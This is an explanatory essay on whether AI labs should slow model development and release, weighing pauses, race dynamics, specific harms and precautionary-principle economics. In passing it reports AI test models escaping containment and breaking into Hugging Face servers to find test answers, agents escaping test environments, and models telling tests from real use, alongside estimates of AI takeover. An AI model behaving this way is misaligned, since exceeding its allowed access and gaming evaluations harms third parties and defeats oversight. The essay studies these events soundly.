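# Should the Risks of a Powerful New Technology Slow Its Release? Speed, Caution and the AI Companies

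## What does it mean for a company to slow down, and what is the argument about?

A company that builds a powerful technology has to decide how fast to build it and how soon to release it. In artificial intelligence, both decisions rest mainly with a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. To train a model, a lab runs huge amounts of text, and then practice tasks, through a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, and adjusts them until the network does the work well. The lab then sells access to the model and starts on the next one.

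Many people, including some who work at the labs, think the possible harms of this technology justify a slower pace. The labs generally do not deny that these harms are possible. All three labs just named have published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the lab promises. But they are in a race, and, as Anthropic in particular has explained at length, a company that slows down by itself may only hand the lead to a competitor.

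### Five ways of going slower

In 2023 a group of forecasters, activists and others who worry about the long-term future debated pausing AI. They all thought AI was dangerous, but according to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse. Some of the confusion arises because "slowing down" can mean several different acts.

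The mildest way for a lab to slow down is to test a finished model for longer before releasing it. The lab only has to delay the launch while its own staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

In a staged release, a lab first gives a model to a few users, then widens access as the model's effects become known. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The method works only while the lab can still withdraw the model. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can cut off one user, or everyone, within minutes. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the copies are on other people's machines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release as separate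 strategies, partly because different levels of risk may call for different ones.

A lab can also withhold a model altogether. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A withheld model can still do useful work. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that a version of the same model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of a project to protect important systems.

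A pause goes further, temporarily stopping training or release and setting conditions for starting again. A pause in training keeps the lab from making anything more capable in the meantime. OpenAI has paused training twice in 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Setting the conditions is the hard part. Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Outsiders can't tell a pause from a permanent stop if nobody has settled how it ends. Without an agreed trigger, a lab can also describe any ordinary delay as a pause.

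Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of AI development across several companies or countries. No lab can do that alone, so in July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools for it.

Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, defines slowing down more loosely in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). This includes moving people and money from risky work to safer work, even if nobody stops anything. It also includes a general fall in funding, and a halt to particular kinds of system until researchers have strong grounds to think them safe. By this definition, a lab that shifts half its computers from making models more capable to making them more reliable has slowed down, even if its customers don't notice.

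### Harm before release

Most public argument about speed concerns when a model goes on sale. Selling a model is part of deployment, which means putting a model to use, inside the company or for customers. Development, which means building and training the model, comes earlier and goes on whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses the result.

People often use "deployment" to mean only public release, although labs frequently use their newest systems internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

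An incident in July 2026 shows why this matters. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards to see the most they could do. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way online and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) said one of the models was a research prototype for internal use that it had never meant to release. Its fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the break-in mainly to that prototype and calls the episode a "warning shot". OpenAI also traced the first unauthorised internet access to May, when it was still training a group of research models that included the prototype.

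OpenAI was already withholding the prototype from all customers, and this did not prevent the harm. A staged release would not have prevented it either. Longer testing might have made things worse, because the harm resulted from a test. Stronger containment could have helped, or a halt to training and testing until that containment was in place.

The models a lab uses internally also affect how fast it develops new ones. Axios reports Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models now write more than 80% of its internal code. A lab that keeps its best model from the public but uses it to build the next one has limited release without slowing development. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made this complaint about Anthropic in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Howard proposed instead that the leading lab agree not to use its top model for frontier research, and that everyone else get access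 to it. Although Howard does not want AI to slow down, the proposal is meant for people who say they do. Outsiders have little means of checking how labs use their models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public cannot measure or govern the risks of internal use without more information from the labs.

### The case for caution

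In its simplest form, the argument that a company should slow down has five premises.

1. Serious harms from more capable AI are credible.
2. Some of those harms are irreversible.
3. Time can reduce them.
4. The benefits that people lose by waiting are smaller than the harms that waiting prevents.
5. The company's own restraint makes a difference to what happens.

Therefore the company should slow down.

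An irreversible harm is one that nobody can undo. A company can recall a faulty product, but nobody can recall an engineered virus that has started a pandemic. When a release could cause irreversible harm, waiting has a special advantage, because the company can still release next year but could never undo the damage. Economists use the term option value for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

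The third premise matters more than it seems to, because delay improves safety only if people use the time well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. But some safety researchers think their work goes best on the most advanced models, just before the dangerous ones arrive. Grace lists this among the common objections to slowing down. If it is right, a year's delay now would improve safety much less than a year's delay later.

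A company may need an argument to avoid causing harm because much of the harm would fall on others. An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides, such as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run its test, but its staff had to detect the intrusion and clean up after it. A lab that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore move faster than it would if all the harm fell on it. Externalities can also be benefits. If a model speeds up the search for a drug, patients gain far more than the lab earns from them, and when the lab delays, those patients suffer a loss that the lab does not count.

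### The reply from the race

The reply has fewer steps.

1. Rivals will not wait.
2. One company's restraint then changes only who leads.
3. A careful leader is better than a careless one.

Therefore a careful company must keep up.

Rivals have ordinary commercial reasons not to wait. One is first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit of entering a market first. Another is that a late product shortens a company's runway, the time it can operate before its money runs out.

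Anthropic has made the fullest case against pausing alone. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its June essay, Anthropic adds that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare agrees that such a pause "would accomplish little". These are predictions, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though the company thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

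The third step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because every lab has a financial reason to believe that it is the careful one. Even if one of them is right, the world has little reason to prefer it as the leader if it never uses any of its lead to improve safety.

There is also a gap between the third step and the conclusion. A lab that wants to influence the frontier has to stay near it in development, but it could train at full speed and still release later than its rivals. Release affects development mostly through money, since customers help pay for the next model. The reply therefore supports fast training more directly than fast release.

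This reply is an objection only to the claim that one company's restraint makes a difference. Someone who gives it can still accept the rest of the case for caution, namely that the harms are credible, that some are irreversible, that time would help and that slowing down is worth the lost benefits. Anthropic's position is close to this. It writes that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing", so long as the least cautious developers do not use it to catch up.

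It therefore matters whether a company slows down unilaterally, while its rivals remain free not to, or under a common rule that binds every competitor equally. If a common rule really holds, rivals do wait, so the first step of the reply is false. Anthropic reorganised its whole framework around this distinction in February 2026. One column now lists what it will do regardless of anyone else, and another lists what it thinks the entire industry should do but will not promise to do alone. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, for example, Anthropic commits to ambitious research projects on security. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even thieves backed by a leading state could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it.

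The policy contains an exception that follows the same logic. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

A common rule doesn't solve the problem if only willing companies follow it. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, worries that regulation could have so many loopholes that it works as an honour system, where the people most concerned about risk would drop out of AI development while the less concerned raced ahead. He also warns of rules with the wrong target, such as limits on deploying models but not on training them.

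### Fact, value and strategy

People who argue about slowing down often talk past one another because their arguments rest on different kinds of premises, and what would settle one premise has no bearing on another.

Whether serious harms are credible, whether some are irreversible and whether time reduces them are factual questions, though mostly about the future. Evidence can change people's minds about them, but it arrives slowly. Anthropic (2026), explaining its new framework, describes a "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would give stronger evidence, but by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. Two people can agree on what the results show and still disagree about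 whether to slow down, if one wants proof of danger before slowing down and the other wants proof of safety before going on.

The claim that waiting does less harm than it prevents is partly a value judgment. Economists can estimate how many people a delayed medicine would have helped, but not how much those people should count against a small chance of catastrophe for everyone. Grace points out that reaching a much better future slightly later is fine for future generations, but that people alive now could die just before it comes. The claim that a careful leader is better than a careless one also rests on both fact and value. It depends on how each would behave and on whose aims one would prefer a powerful technology to serve.

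Whether rivals will wait, and whether one company's restraint changes anything, are strategic questions about how other people will respond. The answers can change because people act on them. If every lab is sure that no other lab will wait, none waits, and each takes the others' speed as proof that it was right.

The best strategy also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Grace compares an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does, with a "suicide race", in which everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In a suicide race, the chance that a rival will build is no reason to build first. AI development presumably lies somewhere between the two, so a lab needs some estimate of how likely disaster is before it can conclude that it must go ahead because its rivals are.

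It also depends on who is asking. A lab that cannot usefully stop alone can still push for a rule that would stop everyone. A government can bind all the labs in its own territory and need only worry about labs abroad. Suppose the United States would pass a law to slow AI but holds back for fear that China would continue. Grace observes that China is then in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree.

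## Which harms from AI are credible, and when would they arrive?

The case for caution starts from the claim that serious harms from AI are credible. The possible harms range from a wrong answer about a medicine to the end of human control over the world. Some are already the subject of lawsuits, while others are only forecast. Whether a given harm is a reason to slow down also depends on whether anyone could undo it, whether delay would reduce it, and who would suffer it.

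*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes the evidence as robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media and from weaknesses in software. For others, especially those that depend on future abilities, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It covers research published before December 2025, so it is now a year old on the fastest-moving questions.

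### Harms that are already here

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that rules should apply to the whole industry. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

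These are allegations, and lawsuits are a poor guide to how common a harm is. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people use "AI companion" apps and that a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. At least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by late 2025, so even a harm that affected one user in 100,000 would affect 7,000 people.

A death is irreversible, but if the states are right, OpenAI could fix the design that contributed to it by making the chatbot less eager to please. Longer testing before release might catch such a fault, but delaying the next model would not help people using the current one. Lawsuits suit this kind of harm fairly well because the victim and the company are both identifiable and the company has money. The states are following an approach that won $942 million from Meta.

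False answers are more common and usually less serious. AI systems still invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that current techniques do not make them reliable enough for many high-stakes uses. A user who notices a mistake can often correct it, but when an AI agent carries out tasks by itself, people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. Delaying a model's release helps only if the lab uses the time to make it more reliable. If the new model already makes fewer mistakes than the current one, users get more false answers while they wait for it.

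Criminals also use AI for scams, blackmail and making sexual images of people without their consent. The same review finds many documented cases but little systematic data on how common these crimes are or how much harm they do. Victims sometimes get their money back, but they can seldom get an image removed everywhere. Holding back a more capable model would do little to prevent these crimes, because the models criminals already have are good enough.

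### Harms of the next few years

AI can find flaws in software that people have missed. By late 2025, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in the real software used in one competition, and criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in their cyberattacks. Finding flaws also helps the people who repair software, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

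Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in software that many websites run on, and report it privately to the developers. The developers then have to write a fix, and every website owner has to install it. If word leaks early, attackers with similar tools can look for the same flaw and break into sites that don't yet have the fix.

In that case the people who found the flaw at least wanted it fixed. If attackers had found it first, website owners would have had no warning. That is a good argument for giving defenders a new model before everyone else, since even a few weeks' head start lets them repair a great deal. Some repairs take much longer. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in early December eight large technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Replacing the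 encryption that banks, governments and phones rely on is a huge job, and it can't protect data that thieves have already read.

Biological weapons could do far more damage, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Their tests mostly measured knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory.

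The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

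Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

This is only partly reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were some signs that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

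So the models of mid-2025 probably did not turn novices into virologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. It does not cover people with real training, who can tell a good answer from a bad one, or the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, so they were out of date by the time they appeared, a difficulty Anthropic described in explaining its framework. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

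The evidence on job losses is still thin. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would not show how many jobs it has eliminated, because a company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway and doesn't have to announce when it hires fewer people because of AI. Economists disagree about what will happen next. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that an open letter in July 2026 called for action on possible near-term economic disruption.

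People who lose jobs to AI can find new work, though someone who never gets a first job in a profession may not recover the lost years. Slowing AI down would mostly postpone these losses, but the delay would still be somewhat useful. If an occupation shrinks over ten years rather than one, it can do so through retirements instead of layoffs.

### Loss of control and concentration of power

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working by themselves for long periods. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability.

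Since then, some well-placed people have become much more worried. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the researcher gave this estimate in the same month, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns.

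Christiano gave more precise figures in a Toronto lecture in November, which Wells quotes at length in *Driverless* (2026). He spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be as unable to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview soon afterwards, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also said that, without a slowdown, there was about a one-in-three chance of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year.

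These numbers are easy to mix up. One is the chance that everyone dies, another is the chance that humans lose control, and a third is the chance that very powerful AI exists at all. Some apply only if nobody slows down. Each is one person's judgment, and nobody has a record of forecasting events like these. The laboratory trial is a rare check on a related kind of forecast. Before its results were known, subject experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the central tasks, against 12% of those without. Both actual figures were below 7%. This miss is a reason to treat such estimates with caution, though one miss doesn't show that forecasters always overrate the danger.

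Like Christiano, more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That shows the worry has spread well beyond a few campaigners. But people can favour slowing down for many reasons, so the figure is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

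Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control AI far more capable than themselves, which suggests that researchers need more time. But he thinks labs are not secure enough to use that time safely. If a lab built a very powerful system and held it back, someone might well steal it or the methods for making it. He therefore wants labs to pause the search for better training methods now, until they can protect what they have, because delaying only the release would come too late.

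Extreme concentration of power has the least direct evidence of these harms, but the argument for it is simple. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. Christiano's fear of systems able to overthrow a government applies equally to systems that obey someone. Learning to control AI could even make this danger worse, because a small group would then have systems that reliably obeyed it.

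Delaying release gives legislators time to set limits on what companies and governments may do with AI. But if a lab withholds its best model from the public and keeps using it internally, it gains an advantage over everyone else. Releasing the model's parameters would spread the power more widely, but it would also permanently allow anyone to misuse the model.

### Which harms call for time?

| Harm | When | Can anyone undo it? | Would delay reduce it? | Who bears it? |
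|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and vulnerable users | Now | The design, yes; a death, no | A little, through longer testing | Users, many of them young, and their families |
| False answers | Now | Often, if someone notices | Only if the lab uses the time to improve reliability | Users and the people who depend on their work |
| Fraud and abusive images | Now | Money sometimes, images rarely | Very little | Victims, most of whom never chose to use AI |
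| AI-found software flaws | Now, and growing | Flaws yes, stolen data no | Yes, if defenders get the model first | Anyone who relies on the software |
| Help with biological weapons | Possibly within a few years | No, once a disease spreads | Yes, if safeguards improve meanwhile | People everywhere |
| Job losses | Beginning | Partly | It spreads them over more years | Workers, especially those starting out |
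| Loss of control | Disputed: a year, decades or never | No | Yes, if control research advances and the delay covers training | Everyone, including future generations |
| Extreme concentration of power | Disputed | Perhaps not for generations | Only if new limits on power follow | Everyone outside the ruling group |

The existence of risks is therefore not enough to justify delaying a release. A parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot has good reason to demand a safer design and compensation, but no particular reason to care whether the next model comes out in March or September. Banks, police and the sites where scams spread should do better at tackling fraud.

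The case for delaying release is strongest when someone has a specific job to finish before the danger arrives and the harm would be permanent if they didn't. Software flaws partly fit that description, and biological weapons and loss of control fit it better. Different harms also call for different kinds of delay. A few weeks of restricted access can greatly improve software security, but would do little if a model were dangerous inside the lab.

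Markets and courts are weakest against the largest harms. Customers who dislike a model's false answers can switch to another model, but switching would not protect them from an epidemic, and nobody could sue the lab after a disaster that left no survivors.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that drastic measures are necessary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly enough for people to stay in charge. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can move: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by companies and institutions. Even if the underlying model is very capable, a hospital still has to buy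 the tool, test it, train its staff and rewrite its procedures. They therefore expect the large effects of AI to take decades.

On this view, the best defence against catastrophe is a resilient society, one that can absorb shocks and recover from them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They describe their view of AI's future as a median outcome and admit that it is uncertain. They do not object to regulation as such, and a review on the legal site Jotwell points out that their argument is compatible with laws to address present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

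Other critics think that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from those present harms. Legislators and regulators have limited time, and working on extinction risk leaves them less of it for problems such as chatbots' effects on teenagers. Bengio and colleagues' review offers some support for this view. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier, partly because a United Nations panel is looking at AI's broader effects. Still, people can worry about both present and future harms. The states sued OpenAI while warnings of an AI takeover were in the news, and they complained of "cyberhacking agents" as well as harm to children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

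The events of 2026 have not settled the argument, because each side reads them differently. Christiano thought the previous three to six months looked like what one would expect "shortly before something really bad". Responding to the year's incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments, Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the word "rogue" is misleading because it makes software sound like a person and hides the important issues. The point about language is fair, but Moody still finds parts of the incidents worrying, and a break-in does the same damage whether or not the program had anything like a motive.

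The two sides also disagree about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from the published version, and was about to sell shares to the public. Those are good reasons to want the evidence published, but they don't make the estimate false. On the other side, the 2026 reply *ai is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay stays popular mainly because people want it to be true.

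Narayanan gave a more substantial answer in September. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but the results have been undramatic. The teams ship somewhat faster and still need humans, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in AI research, with machines doing whatever people can specify as a task and humans staying in control because they do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Those tests date from mid-year, and the group plans to repeat them as models improve.

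This position has shifted a little since 2025. Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They think the main limits are how fast people and organisations can change. That is persuasive about jobs and medicine, where AI has little effect until people adopt it, but less persuasive about harms that need no adoption. The OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face had no customers, and an attacker can exploit a new software flaw before the victim has reorganised.

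The risk of losing control depends heavily on whether humans keep a real part in the research inside the labs. Narayanan agrees, writing that fully automated self-improvement is where the balance between people and AI "can break", and that it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a lab uses. He sees little sign that this step is close. Christiano, who also fears it, thinks it could come within a year and wants the labs to slow down before they find out whether it will.

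## When does it pay to wait before using a risky technology?

People had much the same argument about pesticides, nuclear power and genetically modified crops long before Christiano and Narayanan disagreed about AI. When nobody yet knows whether a technology is dangerous, its makers can hold it back until they find out, or use it until something goes wrong. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly looked for a general principle for choosing between the two, while economists have tried to calculate what a delay is worth.

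### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it exists. It began in environmental policy. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), reports that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of it, but the versions differ so much that two people who invoke the principle may agree on very little.

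The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective precautions. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to this. The principle still has some use, because in a poll from the late 1990s nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem. An AI lab would make the same mistake if it defended releasing a model on the grounds that nobody had proved it dangerous.

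Strong versions of the precautionary principle require much more. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and campaigners issued the Wingspread statement, which covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strongest versions would stop an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Under such a rule, a lab could not release a model until it had proved the model safe.

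Sunstein rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all", not because it is too cautious. Regulating and leaving things alone both create risks, so a principle that forbids every step with a possible serious risk forbids all of them. For example, releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws could help attackers, but withholding it could leave hospitals and banks with flaws that attackers will find by other means. The strong form would forbid both choices, as well as a compromise between them.

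Sunstein argues that people find the principle helpful anyway because they notice only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so the harm a new technology might do seems worse than missing out on its benefits. They also fear dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, more than less memorable ones, such as heat waves. Governments are inconsistent too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

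The legal scholar Noah Sachs disputes this criticism in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He argues that the strong form is meant to make companies research the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed, and that it doesn't require them to remove all risk. This makes good sense for AI, since a lab knows far more about its model than anyone else does. But moving the burden of proof to companies doesn't settle how much proof is enough, which is what most of the argument is about.

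The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to rescue the principle by narrowing it. His version relies on the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. As Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes it, Gardiner would apply the rule only under four conditions:

1. Nobody knows anything about how likely the possible outcomes are.
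2. The precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe.
3. It costs very little.
4. Every alternative might end in catastrophe.

Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that sacrifices little and is certain to work, so Gardiner's rule doesn't help with the hard cases. AI is a hard case because researchers do offer probabilities, however rough, and slowing down means sacrificing a good deal. A single lab also can't be certain that pausing would prevent a catastrophe, because another lab might cause it.

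Steel's own solution keeps the principle general but adds two tests. The first is consistency, which means that a version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. The second is efficiency, which means choosing the precaution with the fewest drawbacks from those that pass the first test. Suppose the principle required stopping any activity that could possibly lead to catastrophe. One lab's pause could possibly lead to catastrophe too, by giving a careless rival the lead, so this version would rule out the pause it was meant to justify. A version that required some scientific evidence of harm might do better. It could justify restricting a model that had done alarmingly well in tests of biological weapons knowledge, as long as nobody had comparable evidence that the restriction itself would be disastrous.

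Sunstein similarly suggests that, under the weak form, weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence legal controls. The labs' safety frameworks resemble this approach, but a lab that accepts it still doesn't know how long to wait. Sunstein's later article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), borrows an answer from finance. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

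### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being worth +100 and a 20% chance of doing irreversible harm worth −300. Using it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Never using it has a value of zero, so if those are the only two options, it is better to use it now.

Suppose its makers can also wait a year, and that waiting reduces the technology's value by 5%. If they will know for certain by then whether it is harmful, they can drop it if it is and use it if it isn't. The expected value of waiting is then 0.8 × 100 = 80, less 5%, which is 76. If they will learn nothing in that year, they will face the same gamble at the end of it, and waiting is worth only 19.

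The whole case for delay comes from what people learn during it. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* traces this idea to work published in 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and by Claude Henry. Environmental economists call the gain from learning before deciding "quasi-option value". A typical example is a forest that a government might clear for farmland when nobody knows what its plants are worth to medicine. If the government keeps the forest for now, it can still clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing.

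The information doesn't have to be perfect. If a year of testing would expose a harmful technology only one time in 50, waiting would be worth slightly more than the 20 points from going ahead. Such weak testing is enough because a year's delay loses only one point out of 20. If the delay lost half the technology's value, the tests would have to catch more than a third of harmful technologies before waiting was the better choice. The answer depends on how much value is lost by waiting as well as on how good the testing is.

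The answer also depends on the 20% chance of harm. If it were 25%, using the technology now would be worth nothing on average. For AI, estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by far more than five points. Some philosophers would give the bad outcome extra weight even if everyone knew the odds exactly. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls this attitude risk-avoidance and defends it as a better basis for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown odds. Anyone who weighted the −300 as if its chance were above 25% would not use the technology now, even though its average value is positive.

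According to *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, and that people should then compare that benefit with the cost as usual. Clearing the forest at once is therefore sometimes still best. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than basic questions about what the forests were worth. The same may be true of AI, where people's estimates of the main benefits and harms differ by much more than any refinement of the method could change them.

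Waiting can also close off options. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where a government that delays emissions controls avoids spending money it could never recover, but also allows warming it may never reverse. Similarly, a lab that delays a medical model can still release it next year, but some of the patients the model could have helped will have died by then.

### When time reveals the danger

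In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) extend this reasoning from the single decision in the worked example to a model of a whole economy. They ask how quickly a new technology should spread from one industry to another while people are still learning whether it is safe.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster at an unpredictable time, after which every industry still using it does serious damage. Some industries can then switch back, but others can't. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example of an industry that can't, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even after everyone can see that they harm learning. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, because a more capable tool does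 more harm when misused.

An industry should switch to the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output the industry gets now. $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and $\alpha$ measures how well the new one suits the industry. The right side is the expected loss. It multiplies the chance that a disaster is coming at all ($\mu$) by the rate at which it would arrive ($\lambda$), the chance that the industry would be unable to switch back ($\eta$), and the loss it would then suffer. That loss is the output the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the damage ($\delta$) exceeds what the new technology produces. The terms underneath convert future losses into today's money, using the discount rate $\rho$ and the growth rates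 of the two technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$.

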